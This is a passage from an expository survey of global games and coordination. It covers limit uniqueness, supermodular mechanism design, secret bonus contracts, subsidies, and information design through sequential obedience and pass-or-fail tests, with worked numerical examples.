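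The problem seems to lie in the half of the proof that derives multiplicity from cycles. Veiel starts from a game with a risk-dominant cycle of best replies, where several actions remain rationalizable, then follows a path from that game to the supermodular game and argues that no action in the cycle can drop out along the way. But the starting game can't be strictly supermodular, because strictly supermodular games have no cycles of best replies. In the example, actions apparently do drop out before the path ends. The test for risk dominance is also weak, since a cycle can pass it when each player is certain that the other is playing an action outside the cycle.

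We also can't tell from a cycle whether the noise matters. It doesn't matter in the previous game, but the four-action game in which the noise decides the outcome has a six-step cycle too, from (2, 1) to (3, 1), (3, 2), (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 3) and back to (2, 1). Veiel's theorem doesn't cover this four-action game because its payoffs aren't quasi-concave.

The example is consistent with the other half of the theorem, which guarantees limit uniqueness when there are no relevant cycles. It is still unknown exactly which supermodular games with cycles have limit uniqueness.

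### What symmetric noise contributes

With many-dimensional signals, it is hard to calculate what a player at the edge of a region believes about the other player. Symmetry lets Veiel avoid this calculation. If several edges meet as the noise vanishes, the regions around them are mirror images, so the beliefs at one edge are a rearrangement of the beliefs at another. Veiel uses this relation to replace the unknown beliefs with an equation in payoff differences alone. With two actions, the equation is the familiar condition that the products of the players' deviation losses are equal.

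Van Damme and Carlsson proved limit uniqueness for two-action games without assuming symmetry. Veiel expects that symmetry could also be dropped for games with more actions but doesn't prove this. There is reason to doubt it, because errors that differ by direction can make the same payoffs favour different equilibria. Symmetric errors avoid this problem because they are the same across every edge, which makes it more surprising that Veiel predicts multiplicity even under symmetric noise.

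Oury's theorem doesn't require symmetric noise. A working-paper version assumes only that the equilibrium selected in some one-dimensional global game doesn't depend on the noise. This makes little difference, since the choice of one-dimensional family doesn't affect which equilibrium is selected.

### Coordinating on a project but not on the split

Without strategic complements, uniqueness can fail for a simpler reason. In another of Veiel's examples, two players each choose high or low production capacity, and a or b. The second choice determines how they split the surplus. If their capacities differ, both get 0. If both choose high capacity, they play matching pennies with a and b for a stake of 1, and if both choose low, they play it for a smaller stake, ε.

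A player who is optimistic about the split expects to win up to 1 with high capacity and up to ε with low capacity. High capacity is then worth choosing if the other player chooses it with probability at least ε/(1 + ε). When ε is 0.1, that threshold is only about 0.09.

As the noise vanishes, both players choose high capacity, which settles the part of the game where they want to coordinate. Their conflict over the split stays unresolved, with both a and b rationalizable, because neither action in a matching-pennies game can spread from signal to signal.

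### Payoffs that depend on a single factor

Golden (2026), in *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games*, looks for payoffs that rule out cycles. A payoff table has rank one if each entry is the product of a number that depends only on the player's own action and a number that depends only on the other player's action. For example, let the values of a player's own low, medium and high actions be 1, 2 and 4, and let the factors for the other player's low, medium and high actions be −2, 1 and 3:

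| Own action | Other plays low | Other plays medium | Other plays high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Medium** | −4 | 2 | 6 |
| **High** | −8 | 4 | 12 |

Golden proves that supermodular games with rank-one payoffs have no better response cycles. Under strict supermodularity, each factor of the payoff can be taken to increase with the action it depends on, so a player gains by moving up when the other player's factor is positive and by moving down when it is negative.

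If both players want to move up, each upward move strengthens the other's reason to move up, so play can't return to its starting point. The same is true if both want to move down. If one wants to move up and the other down, they keep moving in opposite directions until one of the factors changes sign. Both then want to move the same way, so play can't return to its starting point in this case either.

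Golden combines this result with Veiel's theorem to conclude that limit uniqueness holds for any number of actions if the game is also quasi-concave. The four-by-four example does not affect the half of the theorem that this argument uses.

The result is less general than it sounds, because only the lowest and highest actions can ever be strict best replies. The highest action is best if the expected value of the other player's factor is positive, the lowest is best if it is negative, and all actions are equally good if it is zero. In the table, no belief makes medium the only best reply, so the game is close to one with two actions.

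Limit uniqueness at rank one follows from Oury's theorem, without Veiel's theorem or symmetric noise. Suppose that the lowest factor is negative and the highest is positive for both players. Player i is then willing to take the highest action if the other player does so with some probability pᵢ and otherwise takes the lowest action. Player i is willing to take the lowest action if the other player does so with probability 1 − pᵢ and otherwise takes the highest. Apart from ties, either p₁ + p₂ or (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) is less than one. In the first case the equilibrium in which both players take the highest action is selected, and in the second the one in which both take the lowest, whatever the noise. In the table, each player is willing to take the high action if the other does so with probability 2/5. The two probabilities add up to 4/5, so both players take the high action.

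Many games have no cycles even though their payoffs don't have rank one. Suppose each of two players chooses an effort level and gets the product of the two efforts minus half the square of their own effort. The squared term raises the rank to two and makes intermediate efforts worth choosing. But the product of the two efforts minus half the sum of their squares is a potential, so there are no cycles.

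### How small a cycle can be

Golden also shows that a better response cycle in a supermodular game has at least six steps and needs at least three actions for each player. To see why four steps aren't enough, suppose that player 1 moves up, player 2 moves up, player 1 moves back down and player 2 moves back down. Player 1 gained from moving up when player 2's action was low, and with strategic complements the gain is even larger once player 2's action is high, so moving back down can't be an improvement. If player 2 moves down first, the same contradiction arises for player 2.

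A computer search for longer cycles found that eight steps are possible when both players have four actions but not when either has three. Golden conjectures that a cycle in which each player moves T times needs at least T actions per player.

Golden gives a three-action example in which both payoff tables have rank two and there is a six-step cycle. The example shows that the result about cycles doesn't extend to rank two, but not that limit uniqueness fails, because the payoffs aren't quasi-concave. For instance, when player 2 takes the middle action, player 1's payoffs from the three actions are about 0.50, 0.37 and 0.54, so the middle action gives player 1 less than either of the others.

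Small departures from rank one don't create cycles as long as every change of action clearly changes the player's payoff. In the table above, switching actions changes a player's own payoff by at least 1. If every payoff in the table shifts by less than 1/2, each player still ranks the actions in the same order against every action of the other player, so no cycle can appear.

### Learning the payoffs from many markets

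Golden also considers two firms that compete in many markets with the same underlying payoffs. In each market, a firm observes every payoff with a small error, and a few observations may be badly wrong. The firm takes the median of its observations of each payoff across the markets, so a few bad observations have little effect. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to the noise in the individual markets. It helps that some error remains, because firms that knew the payoffs exactly could again have several equilibria.

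Golden proves that, when the true payoffs have rank one and no factor is zero, the medians almost always describe a game without cycles once the noise is small. Limit uniqueness in this setting is only a conjecture. The errors in the medians needn't be symmetric, so Veiel's theorem doesn't cover them. Oury's theorem might give a shorter proof because it doesn't require symmetry, but someone would first have to check that the errors meet its other conditions.

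### Two targets instead of one

A second dimension also arises when people can coordinate on one of two targets. Vonnák (2018), in *Multidimensional global games and some applications*, studies a large population whose members each choose target A, target B or a safe option. Each target has its own fundamental, θ_A or θ_B, and becomes more attractive as more people choose it. A person chooses A if the expected value of θ_A plus the share choosing A exceeds both a constant n and the corresponding value for B. Everyone starts with a flat prior and receives a noisy signal about each fundamental.

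If A were the only target, people would choose it when their signal about it was above n − 1/2. With two targets, the cutoff for A rises with the signal about B, because a better signal about B suggests that other people will choose B, leaving fewer to support A.

Vonnák proves that the cutoff with two targets is always above n − 1/2. Some people would therefore choose A if it were the only target but choose the safe option when B is also available. This group grows as the part of the error common to both signals gets larger.

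One of Vonnák's applications is the choice of currency for oil contracts. A seller might switch from the dollar to the euro if the euro were the only alternative, but stay with the dollar if the pound were also available, because other sellers might split between the euro and the pound. Another is joint European bonds. Combining two countries' debts gives speculators a single target, which can make an attack more likely when the countries have similar fundamentals.

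Vonnák proves that there is only one equilibrium in monotone strategies, in which a better signal about a target never makes a person less likely to choose it or more likely to choose the other one. The proof requires

(2σ_A + σ_B) / (σ_A σ_B) < 2√π × √(1 − ρ²)

and the same condition with A and B exchanged, where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the errors and ρ is their correlation. If the errors are uncorrelated and equally large, their standard deviation must be above about 0.85. This is a lot of noise, since the share of people choosing a target can only vary between 0 and 1. The condition also excludes the case of vanishing noise, where limit uniqueness would apply.

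This restriction comes from the method of proof. The shifting argument that *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* uses for one-dimensional signals also works here. The actions can be ordered with B lowest, the safe option in the middle and A highest. When others move up in this order, the share choosing A never falls and the share choosing B never rises, so moving up never becomes less attractive. The actions are therefore strategic complements, and there is a highest and a lowest equilibrium.

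The proof differs from the one-dimensional proof only in the choice of shift, which raises the signal about A and lowers the signal about B by the same amount, d. This makes every step up worth at least d more. As before, the smallest shift that brings the lowest equilibrium up to the highest must then be zero, so the two equilibria coincide at any level of noise.

This argument needs strategic complements at every possible signal. It doesn't directly apply to signals about entire payoff tables, because those signals can also indicate games such as matching pennies.

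## Payments and rules designed to leave one outcome

The payoffs in the games so far were fixed, but a firm or a government can often choose them through bonuses, taxes or subsidies. Suppose a firm has two workers, and effort costs each of them 1. If one works, the project's chance of success rises by 0.2, and if the other works too, it rises by another 0.4. The firm can't observe effort, so it promises each worker a bonus of 2.5 if the project succeeds. A worker who expects the other to work gains 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 from working, which just covers the cost, so with a slightly larger bonus, both working is an equilibrium. But a worker who expects the other to shirk gains only about 0.5 from working, so neither working is also an equilibrium.

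Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. Many of its results show only that the desired outcome is an equilibrium, whereas unique implementation requires it to be the only one.

### Making honest reports reinforce each other

In *Supermodular mechanism design*, Mathevet (2010) proposes making the players' choices strategic complements, but only as strongly as necessary. In the main example, a planner chooses the amount x of a public good for two people. Their private types, t₁ and t₂, measure how much they want the good and are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Person 1's benefit is t₁x − x² and person 2's is t₂x + x²/2, so their total benefit is greatest when x = t₁ + t₂. The planner asks both people for their types and provides the sum of their answers.

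A standard scheme pays each person the benefit the other can expect from that person's report, so telling the truth is best if the other does too. Suppose person 1 expects person 2 to exaggerate by e₂ on average, and person 2 expects person 1 to exaggerate by e₁. Their best reports are t₁ − 2e₂ and t₂ + e₁, as long as these lie between 0 and 1. Truth-telling is the only equilibrium, but people who learn by trial and error may never reach it. If person 1 exaggerates by 0.1, so does person 2. Person 1 then understates by about 0.2, person 2 does the same, and the swings continue.

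Mathevet adds a payment to each person i of

ρᵢ × (own report) × (other's report − 1/2).

This payment rewards a high report if the other report is above average and penalizes it if the other is below average. If the other person is truthful, the payment averages zero whatever person i reports, so truth-telling remains an equilibrium. The best reports become t₁ + (ρ₁ − 2)e₂ and t₂ + (ρ₂ + 1)e₁, so the reports are strategic complements when ρ₁ is at least 2 and ρ₂ is at least −1.

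| ρ₁ | ρ₂ | Person 1's response to e₂ | Person 2's response to e₁ | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 | Truth only, but learning can cycle |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Truth only, and deletion leads to it |
| 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Truth, and two in which both overstate or both understate by about 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Truth, and two in which both always report 1 or both always report 0 |

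When the reports are complements, extra equilibria appear if the product of the two responses exceeds 1, because one person's small exaggeration then leads the other to exaggerate, which leads the first to exaggerate even more. Mathevet proves more generally that weaker complementarities never widen the range of equilibria, so a planner should use the weakest ones available. In the example, complementarities are weakest at ρ₁ = 2 and ρ₂ = −1, where each person's best report no longer depends on the other's and truth-telling is dominant.

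The planner may also want the payments to add up to zero, so that no money enters or leaves the group. That is impossible here if the reports are to be complements. However, Mathevet shows that with at least three people, an efficient decision can always be combined with balanced payments and strategic complements, provided there is a limit to how strongly the original game makes reports substitutes. The approach also has some experimental support. Mathevet cites Paul Healy, who tested five mechanisms for funding public goods and found that people learned to play the equilibrium only in the supermodular ones.

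The planner needs to know the distribution of types. If the average type were 0.6 instead of 0.5, both people in the second row of the table would want to exaggerate by 0.05 even if the other were truthful. Types must also be independent, or the extra payment would not average zero for every type. People must trust the planner to make payments that vary a lot. With ρ₁ = 2.5, if person 1 reports 0.8, they gain an extra 0.8 when the other person reports 0.9 and lose 0.6 when the other person reports 0.2. The theory assumes that people care only about the average of these payments, not how much they vary.

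### Bounds on how far apart the outcomes can be

*Sentiments and rationalizability* (Mathevet, 2010) proves two theorems that limit what players can rationally do in games with strategic complements. The theorems use two properties of the players' beliefs and don't require players to share a prior or even update by Bayes' rule.

One is type-sensitivity, or how strongly a player's beliefs respond to the player's type, which in a global game is the signal. (The name comes from the published version, Mathevet (2014), *Beliefs and rationalizability in games with complementarities*; the earlier paper calls it confidence.) Suppose a player's signal rises by v, and let A(v) be the smallest resulting upward shift in the player's beliefs about θ. Now suppose the other players also raise their cutoffs by v. The higher cutoffs make them less willing to invest, but the player's higher signal suggests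 that their signals are higher too. Let D(v) be the largest possible fall in the player's estimate of the others' investment. Mathevet calculates this fall separately for each value of θ, with θ itself rising by A(v).

Suppose the lowest and highest equilibrium cutoffs in the investment game differ, and consider the player whose cutoff rises most between the two equilibria, by v. At the higher cutoff, this player expects θ to be higher by at least A(v) and the probability that the other invests to be lower by at most D(v). The player is indifferent at both cutoffs, so A(v) can't be greater than D(v). Therefore, if A(v) is greater than D(v) for every positive v, there is only one equilibrium and each player has only one rationalizable strategy. In other games, the comparison also depends on payoffs, and uniqueness is easier to obtain when payoffs respond more to θ and complementarities are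 weaker.

With a flat prior, A(v) = v and D(v) = 0, because shifting θ, the signal and the cutoffs by the same amount doesn't change anyone's beliefs about who is above a cutoff. The equilibrium is therefore unique at any noise level. The same is true when both players think there is a 70 percent chance that the other has the higher signal, as in the model of investor sentiments, even though they have no common prior.

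With a common normal prior, A(v) is greater than D(v) for every positive v exactly when √β/α is at least 0.40, the familiar condition from the regime-change game. For any fixed prior, this condition holds once the noise is small enough, which gives the standard uniqueness result. When the condition fails, the theorem still limits the range of outcomes. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for the prior and 0.05 for the errors, the lowest and highest cutoffs can't be more than 1.23 apart. With a prior mean of 1/2, they are about 1.14 apart.

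The equilibrium can be unique even when a player's type reveals nothing about the other players' types. Mathevet applies the theorem to an arms race in which two countries have independent private costs of arming. A country gains μ if it alone arms and loses d if only the other country arms. The equilibrium is unique if the density of costs is everywhere below 1/(d − μ). Costs are then spread out enough that a change in one country's cutoff has little effect on the other country, much as widely dispersed priors stabilize Kuhle's game.

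The other property is optimism. A player becomes more optimistic if the same signal now leads them to expect a higher θ or more investment by others. Mathevet's second theorem gives the minimum shift in behaviour that must follow. For example, if both players raise the probability that the other has the higher signal from 0.5 to 0.7, the theorem implies that the cutoff falls by at least 0.2, and the actual fall is exactly 0.2. Greater optimism shifts behaviour more when beliefs are less sensitive to signals, because it then takes a much worse signal to offset it.

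To use these bounds, a designer needs to know only how weakly the players' beliefs might respond to signals, not the beliefs in full. The designer can then choose payoffs that satisfy the condition for a unique equilibrium.

### Paying workers for a joint project

The firm with two workers can eliminate the bad equilibrium by paying one of them enough to work even if the other doesn't. That worker's effort raises the chance of success by at least 0.2, so a bonus of 1/0.2 = 5 is enough. The other worker can then count on the first to work and needs a bonus of only 1/0.4 = 2.5. The bonuses total 7.5, plus a tiny amount to break ties. Eyal Winter showed in 2004 that, when contracts are public and efforts are complements, the cheapest such scheme pays identical workers differently.

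*Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2021) shows that the firm can pay less by keeping contracts private. If each worker thinks they are equally likely to be first or second in the order, they expect their effort to add 0.3 on average. Each then needs a bonus of 1/0.3 = 3.33, for a total of about 6.67.

This saves money because each worker's bonus is one divided by that worker's expected contribution. Raising the first worker's expected contribution from 0.2 to 0.3 reduces the first bonus by 1.67, while lowering the second worker's from 0.4 to 0.3 increases the second bonus by only 0.83.

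This agrees with the main theorem of Halac and colleagues, which reduces the firm's problem to choosing the probability of each possible order. If worker 1 is first with probability r, the bonuses total

1/(0.4 − 0.2r) + 1/(0.2 + 0.2r).

The total is 7.5 when r is 0 or 1 and reaches its minimum of 6.67 at r = 1/2. The firm pays only if the project succeeds, so its expected cost is this total times the chance of success when both work. If the project can't succeed without effort, that chance is 0.6, and the expected cost falls from 4.5 when r is 0 or 1 to 4 at r = 1/2.

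The firm can't just offer both workers 3.33, because if both knew this, it would again be an equilibrium for neither to work. Instead, it can pick a whole number n at random from 1 to m, then toss a coin to decide which worker gets n and which gets n + 1. Each worker sees only their own number and bonus. The bonus is 5 for the number 1, 2.5 for the number m + 1, and 3.33 for every number in between.

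A worker with the number 1 works whatever the other does. A worker with the number 2 thinks the other is equally likely to have 1 or 3. Since a worker with 1 will work, the expected contribution is at least 0.3, so a worker with 2 works too. The same reasoning applies to 3, 4 and so on. This resembles the e-mail game. Each worker in the middle has a rank belief of 1/2, as in a global game with very precise signals. The average total bonus is 6.67 + 0.83/m, which is 7.5 when m is 1, 6.75 when it is 10 and 6.675 when it is 100.

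Identical workers almost always receive the same bonus under this scheme, and Halac and colleagues prove that systematically paying them differently would cost the firm more. If the workers' costs of effort differ, the firm should make the one with the lower cost more likely to be first. By their formula, if worker 1's cost is 1, the firm benefits from keeping some uncertainty about the order until worker 2's cost reaches 4.

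The firm must know the workers' costs and how their efforts affect the chance of success. It must also commit to the random draw, because once the workers believed in it, the firm could save money by secretly never offering the bonus of 5. The contracts must also stay secret between the workers. If workers can prove to each other what their contracts say, in one equilibrium they do so, and the firm does no better than with public contracts. Halac and colleagues suggest this is one reason many firms forbid employees to discuss their pay.

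The firm can make the equilibrium unique at almost no extra cost if workers don't have to know their own bonuses. Suppose each worker independently has a 1 percent chance of a guaranteed bonus of 5. Any other worker receives 250 if the colleague has the guarantee and nothing otherwise. A worker without the guarantee thinks there is a 1 percent chance of the large bonus. In that case the colleague is sure to work, so effort raises the worker's expected bonus by 0.01 × 250 × 0.4 = 1. The expected bonuses total 5.05, barely more than the 5 needed to make work one equilibrium among several. But the workers must be willing to work for a small chance of a very large bonus and trust the firm to pay it.

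### Whom to subsidize

The firm can make one worker more confident of being second only by making the other less confident. Sákovics and Steiner (2009), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, find a similar constraint in a global game with a large population and use it to work out whom a government should subsidize.

A project succeeds if the share of people who invest reaches θ, as in the regime-change game. People belong to groups with different incentives. Members of group g, a share m_g of the population, pay c_g to invest and receive b_g if the project succeeds. Everyone has a very precise private signal of θ, and each group has its own cutoff.

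In a population of identical players, someone at the cutoff considers every proportion of investors equally likely. With several groups, this no longer holds for each group separately. People at the cutoff of a keen group may expect little investment, because more reluctant groups stay out at similar signals, while people at the cutoff of a reluctant group may expect a lot. Sákovics and Steiner prove that the average of these beliefs, weighted by group size, still gives every proportion equal probability.

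We can see why by measuring each signal by its distance from the cutoff of the player's own group. Under a flat prior, a player who is exactly at her cutoff but has forgotten which group she belongs to considers every share of others on the investing side of their cutoffs equally likely. This belief must also equal the average of the beliefs she would hold as a member of each group.

Let θ\* be the highest value of θ at which the project succeeds. The average probability of success among people at the cutoffs is then 1 − θ\*. Someone at group g's cutoff is indifferent, so she must think that success has probability c_g/b_g. Putting the two together gives

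θ\* = 1 − Σ m_g c_g/b_g.

With a single group and a benefit of 1, this is the standard threshold, 1 − c.

Suppose the government can spend s per head of the population on reducing one group's cost. Each member of that group gets s/m_g, so the threshold rises by s/b_g. This rise doesn't depend on the group's size or cost, so the subsidy has the greatest effect on the group with the lowest benefit. For example, suppose two groups are the same size, one with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the other with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 3. If s is 0.1, the threshold rises by 0.05 when the subsidy goes to the first group and by 0.02 when it goes to the second.

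| Who receives the subsidy | Project succeeds up to θ\* |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.45 |
| The group with a benefit of 2 | 0.50 |
| The group with a benefit of 5 | 0.47 |

The group with the higher benefit is more reluctant, since its members invest only if success has a probability of at least 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the other group. Even so, reducing the cost by 0.2 has a smaller effect on this group, lowering the probability it requires by 0.04, compared with 0.1 for the other. Because average optimism is fixed, any optimism one group no longer needs is available to the other.

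The form of the subsidy matters too. If the government instead paid the group with the lower benefit an extra 0.2 only after the project succeeded, the formula would give a threshold of about 0.47 instead of 0.50. People at the cutoff doubt that the project will succeed, so they value this promise less than a guaranteed reduction in cost.

The government needs to know how much each group would benefit, but not θ or the distribution of the signal errors. If some groups contribute more to the project than others, Sákovics and Steiner recommend subsidizing the group with the highest ratio of contribution to benefit. The government must also commit to the subsidy before people decide. If it first learned something about θ, its choice of subsidy could act as a public signal. The constraint on average beliefs depends on a common prior. Without one, everyone can be optimistic at the same time, as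 in the sentiments model.

### Trading tokens to pool information

A designer might also try to get players to share what they know about θ before they invest. But a player with moderately good news wants to exaggerate it so that others will invest more. Veiel proposes a market in worthless tokens that makes optimistic reports expensive. Each possible value of θ has its own prime number, and players buy more tokens to report higher values. The market price reveals the product of all the primes they report.

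For example, suppose the values 1, 2 and 3 are assigned the primes 2, 3 and 5. One player knows that θ is 1 or 2, and the other knows that it is 2 or 3. Multiplying the primes for the values each player considers possible gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 90. Since only 3 appears twice, both players can tell that θ is 2. The method works if the true value is always the only one that every player considers possible.

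Veiel shows that honest trading is an equilibrium when the tokens cost enough and payoffs are sufficiently concave, but does not show that it is the only equilibrium. Investment may fail even after honest trading, because nobody investing is always an equilibrium in Veiel's game. The price makes θ common knowledge, which removes the private uncertainty that makes the equilibrium unique in a global game.

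## Information chosen by a designer, at once or in stages

A designer who can't change the payoffs may still be able to choose what players learn about them, as when a regulator decides what to publish about a bank. How much the designer can achieve this way depends on which equilibrium the players are expected to choose.

### Why recommendations may not be enough

An optimistic designer assumes the players will choose the equilibrium she likes best. She only needs to privately recommend an action to each player, in such a way that the recommendations are obedient, meaning that each player wants to follow their own if the others follow theirs. More complicated messages gain her nothing, because a player who would take an action after such a message would also take it if she simply recommended it.

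A designer who prepares for the worst equilibrium may need to tell players more than which action to take. *What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example in which two players each have a target action. One player, the leader, always does better by choosing their target. The other, the follower, does better by choosing their target if the leader does so and avoiding it otherwise. If the designer only recommends the targets, neither player knows who is the leader, and on average each wants to do what the other does. Both players obeying and both disobeying are then equilibria. If the designer also tells them their roles, the leader obeys, so the follower does too, and this is the only equilibrium.

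Whitmeyer proves that when payoffs are uncertain, recommendations are guaranteed to be enough only if the designer assumes players will play the equilibrium she prefers. When players already know the payoffs, no message can remove an equilibrium, because players can ignore it.

### Sequential obedience

In *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020) work out what a cautious designer can achieve when players have two actions and the actions are strategic complements. In their main example, investing costs 7 for player 1 and 8 for player 2. A player who invests receives θ, plus 3 if the other player also invests. θ is equally likely to be 9 (a good project) or 0 (a bad one). The designer sees θ and wants as many players as possible to invest.

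An optimistic designer tells player 1 always to invest, and tells player 2 to invest whenever the project is good and four times out of five when it is bad. When told to invest, player 2 believes the project is good with probability 5/9 and just breaks even by investing. If both players follow the advice, 1.9 of them invest on average. However, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to invest, because a player who expects to invest alone expects a loss.

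To find out what a cautious designer can do, imagine that she approaches the players one at a time, in a random order, and recommends investing. Players know how likely each order is but not their own place in it. An outcome satisfies sequential obedience if, for some distribution of orders, every player would follow the recommendation while expecting only those approached earlier to invest. In symbols, every player i must satisfy

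Σ ν(γ, θ) × dᵢ(players before i in γ, θ) ≥ 0,

where ν(γ, θ) is the probability of order γ together with the value θ, dᵢ is player i's gain from investing, and the sum runs over all values of θ and all orders that include i.

Morris and colleagues assume that investing is dominant for everyone at some value of θ. They prove that a cautious designer can come as close as she likes to an outcome if and only if it satisfies obedience and sequential obedience. Both conditions are lists of linear inequalities, so the designer's problem becomes a linear program, as in *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026).

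Suppose the designer recommends investing to both players whenever the project is good and half the time when it is bad. After this recommendation, the project is good with probability 2/3. Player 1 then expects to lose 1 by investing alone and to gain 2 by investing together, while player 2 expects to lose 2 or gain 1. If player 1 comes first with probability 2/3, their expected gains are

- Player 1: 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0
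- Player 2: 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × 1 = 0

Both are just willing to invest. The designer can't recommend investing in bad projects more often than this. If the project is good with probability p, the two gains add up to 18p − 12 in either order, which is negative when p is below 2/3.

| Designer | Messages | Average number of investors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Reveals θ | 1 |
| Cautious | Best public message | 1.29 |
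| Cautious | Best private messages | 1.5 |
| Optimistic | Best private messages | 1.9 |

A public message does worse because it has to make player 1 willing to invest alone, which requires a probability of 7/9 that the project is good.

### Why the best messages resemble a global game

The order is only a way to test an outcome, and the designer can send all the messages at once. Suppose she recommends investing in only 40 percent of bad projects, so that the players are strictly willing to invest. She then numbers the players as in the scheme for secret bonuses. The player who comes first in the order gets a random whole number n, drawn from a very wide range, and the other gets n + 1. For a small share of the good projects, she instead sends both players the number 1. This share must still be much larger than the chance that a player gets a 1 from the random draw.

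A player who receives a 1 is therefore almost certain that the project is good and invests whatever the other does. On receiving a 2, player 1 thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the other player has a 1, while player 2 thinks the chance is 2/3. Since a player with a 1 invests, both expect a gain of at least about 0.43 from investing, and the same then holds at every higher number. For the remaining bad projects, the designer tells both players that the project is bad, so they stay out.

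As with signals in a global game, each player knows the other's number approximately but doesn't know whose is lower. The probabilities that the two players assign to the other having the lower number again add up to one, so the designer, like the firm with secret bonuses, can make one player more confident only by making the other less confident.

The best private messages also follow the risk-dominance rule. When the project is good with probability 2/3, the product of the players' losses from deviating is 2 at both equilibria, so investing is just risk-dominant. The designer includes as many bad projects as she can while keeping investing risk-dominant, which changes the average payoffs to which the rule applies.

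Morris and colleagues also show that if players' payoffs aren't too different and the designer doesn't prefer them to act differently, a cautious designer does best by making everyone act alike. This may not be best for an optimistic designer, as the example shows. In both cases, she must commit to her messages before she sees θ. Otherwise she would recommend investing in every bad project, and players would stop believing her. She doesn't need to observe what the players do.

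### Designing with ordinary noisy signals

*Implementation via Information Design Using Global Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2022) shows that, in the investment game with a large population, the designer can use the signals of a standard global game. The designer first announces whether θ is above some level t. If it is, each player receives a noisy signal of an artificial number. This number reveals only whether θ is in a small region at the top, where investing is dominant. Investment then spreads from high signals to low ones as long as the average of θ above t is greater than 1/2, the standard cutoff.

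For example, suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 2.

| What players learn | Everyone invests if θ is above | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Very precise private signals of θ | 0.5 | 30% |
| Announcement only, worst equilibrium | 0 | 40% |
| Announcement and artificial signals, worst equilibrium | −1 | 60% |
| Announcement only, best equilibrium | −2 | 80% |

With the artificial signals, players invest even at some values of θ where each would lose money no matter how many others invested. They do so because they can't tell these values apart from much better ones.

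Olivier Gossner and Rafael Veiel show, in a chapter of Veiel's thesis, that information of this general kind is enough for any game with finitely many players and actions, including games without strategic complements. Any distribution of rationalizable outcomes that players with a common prior could reach under some information can also arise when each player sees only a signal with finitely many possible values, which amounts to a recommendation, and a common number with individual noise added.

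A player learns from the recommendation which actions survive deletion. The noisy number represents the round in which deletion reaches that player. In an example where two players choose between two technologies, deletion reaches them at most one round apart. As with the numbers n and n + 1, neither player knows which of them it reached first.

An outcome here is the set of actions that survive for each player, which can contain more than one action. A designer who wants uniqueness must choose an outcome in which only one action survives for each player. Finitely many linear inequalities again describe the set of possible outcomes.

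### Pass-or-fail tests

Players often have private information, and a regulator may be able to disclose information only publicly. Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, study a cautious designer in this position. They show that her best policy makes all players take the same action without letting them learn θ perfectly.

A regime-change game in which the designer wants the status quo to survive shows why. For any policy, she can work out who attacks in its worst equilibrium, then add an announcement of whether the status quo would survive that attack. If she says it would, she rules out only values of θ at which attacking succeeds, so players have less reason to attack than before at every round of deletion. The attack is therefore no larger than before, and the status quo survives it. Since everyone can work this out, nobody attacks.

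The announcement determines the outcome without revealing others' beliefs. A player with an alarming signal may stay out only because the status quo passed, while another would have stayed out anyway, and neither knows which kind the others are. This uncertainty helps the designer, because if she published θ, players could coordinate an attack on any status quo whose strength is at most 1.

We can calculate how much a test helps when players have a flat prior and it passes every status quo stronger than t. Suppose players attack when their signals are below x\*, and that this brings down every status quo up to θ\*. Without a test, a player at the cutoff gives success a probability of 1 − θ\*. After a pass, this falls to

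1 − θ\* / Φ(√β(x\* − t)).

The designer can lower t as long as this probability stays below the cost of attacking at every cutoff. With a cost of 0.3, the worst equilibrium has the following results.

| Public information | Falls up to θ = (errors of 0.1) | Falls up to θ = (errors of 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| θ itself | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Most generous reliable test | 0.54 | 0.22 |

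The test helps more when private signals are noisier, because players then rely on it more.

A single passing grade is enough if higher signals are relatively more likely at higher values of θ, a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio property. The worst equilibrium then has a cutoff after any announcement. If nobody attacks after any of several announcements, then at every possible cutoff a player would refuse to attack after each of them, and so would also refuse without knowing which one the designer had made. The designer can therefore combine them into one "pass". Without the property, different announcements may prevent an attack through different chains of reasoning, which may fail once the announcements are combined.

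The designer must observe θ well enough to judge whether the status quo passes or fails, but she does not need to know the players' signals. She must also commit to announcing a failure, even though doing so triggers the attack she wants to avoid.

### Letting players move in groups

The designer needs to know much less about θ if the players don't all move at once. In *Diffusing Coordination Risk* (Basak and Zhou, 2020), players decide in sequence whether to attack, without seeing what earlier players did. From time to time, the designer announces whether the status quo has survived so far. If she does this often enough, there is only one equilibrium in cutoff strategies. In that equilibrium, players never attack after hearing that the status quo has survived, whatever their private signals.

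Suppose attacking costs 0.3, players have a flat prior, and the errors in their signals have a standard deviation of 0.1. If everyone moves at once, every status quo with strength θ below 0.7 falls. Suppose instead that ten equal groups of players move one after another. Before the first group moves, the designer announces whether θ is above 0, and before each later group moves, she announces whether the status quo still stands.

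**Period 10.** The last group can succeed only if the status quo has at most 0.1 of its strength left. Suppose that a share s of the group would attack the strongest status quo that it could bring down. After a pass, a player at the group's cutoff gives success a probability of at most

1 − s / Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + s).

This is never above about 0.28, below the cost of 0.3, so nobody in the last group attacks, however many players attacked earlier.

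The players in period 9 know that the last group won't attack after a pass, so they can gain only if their own group brings down the status quo. They therefore face the same calculation as the last group and don't attack either.

The same reasoning applies to each earlier group, from period 8 back to period 1, so no one attacks and every status quo with a strength above 0 survives.

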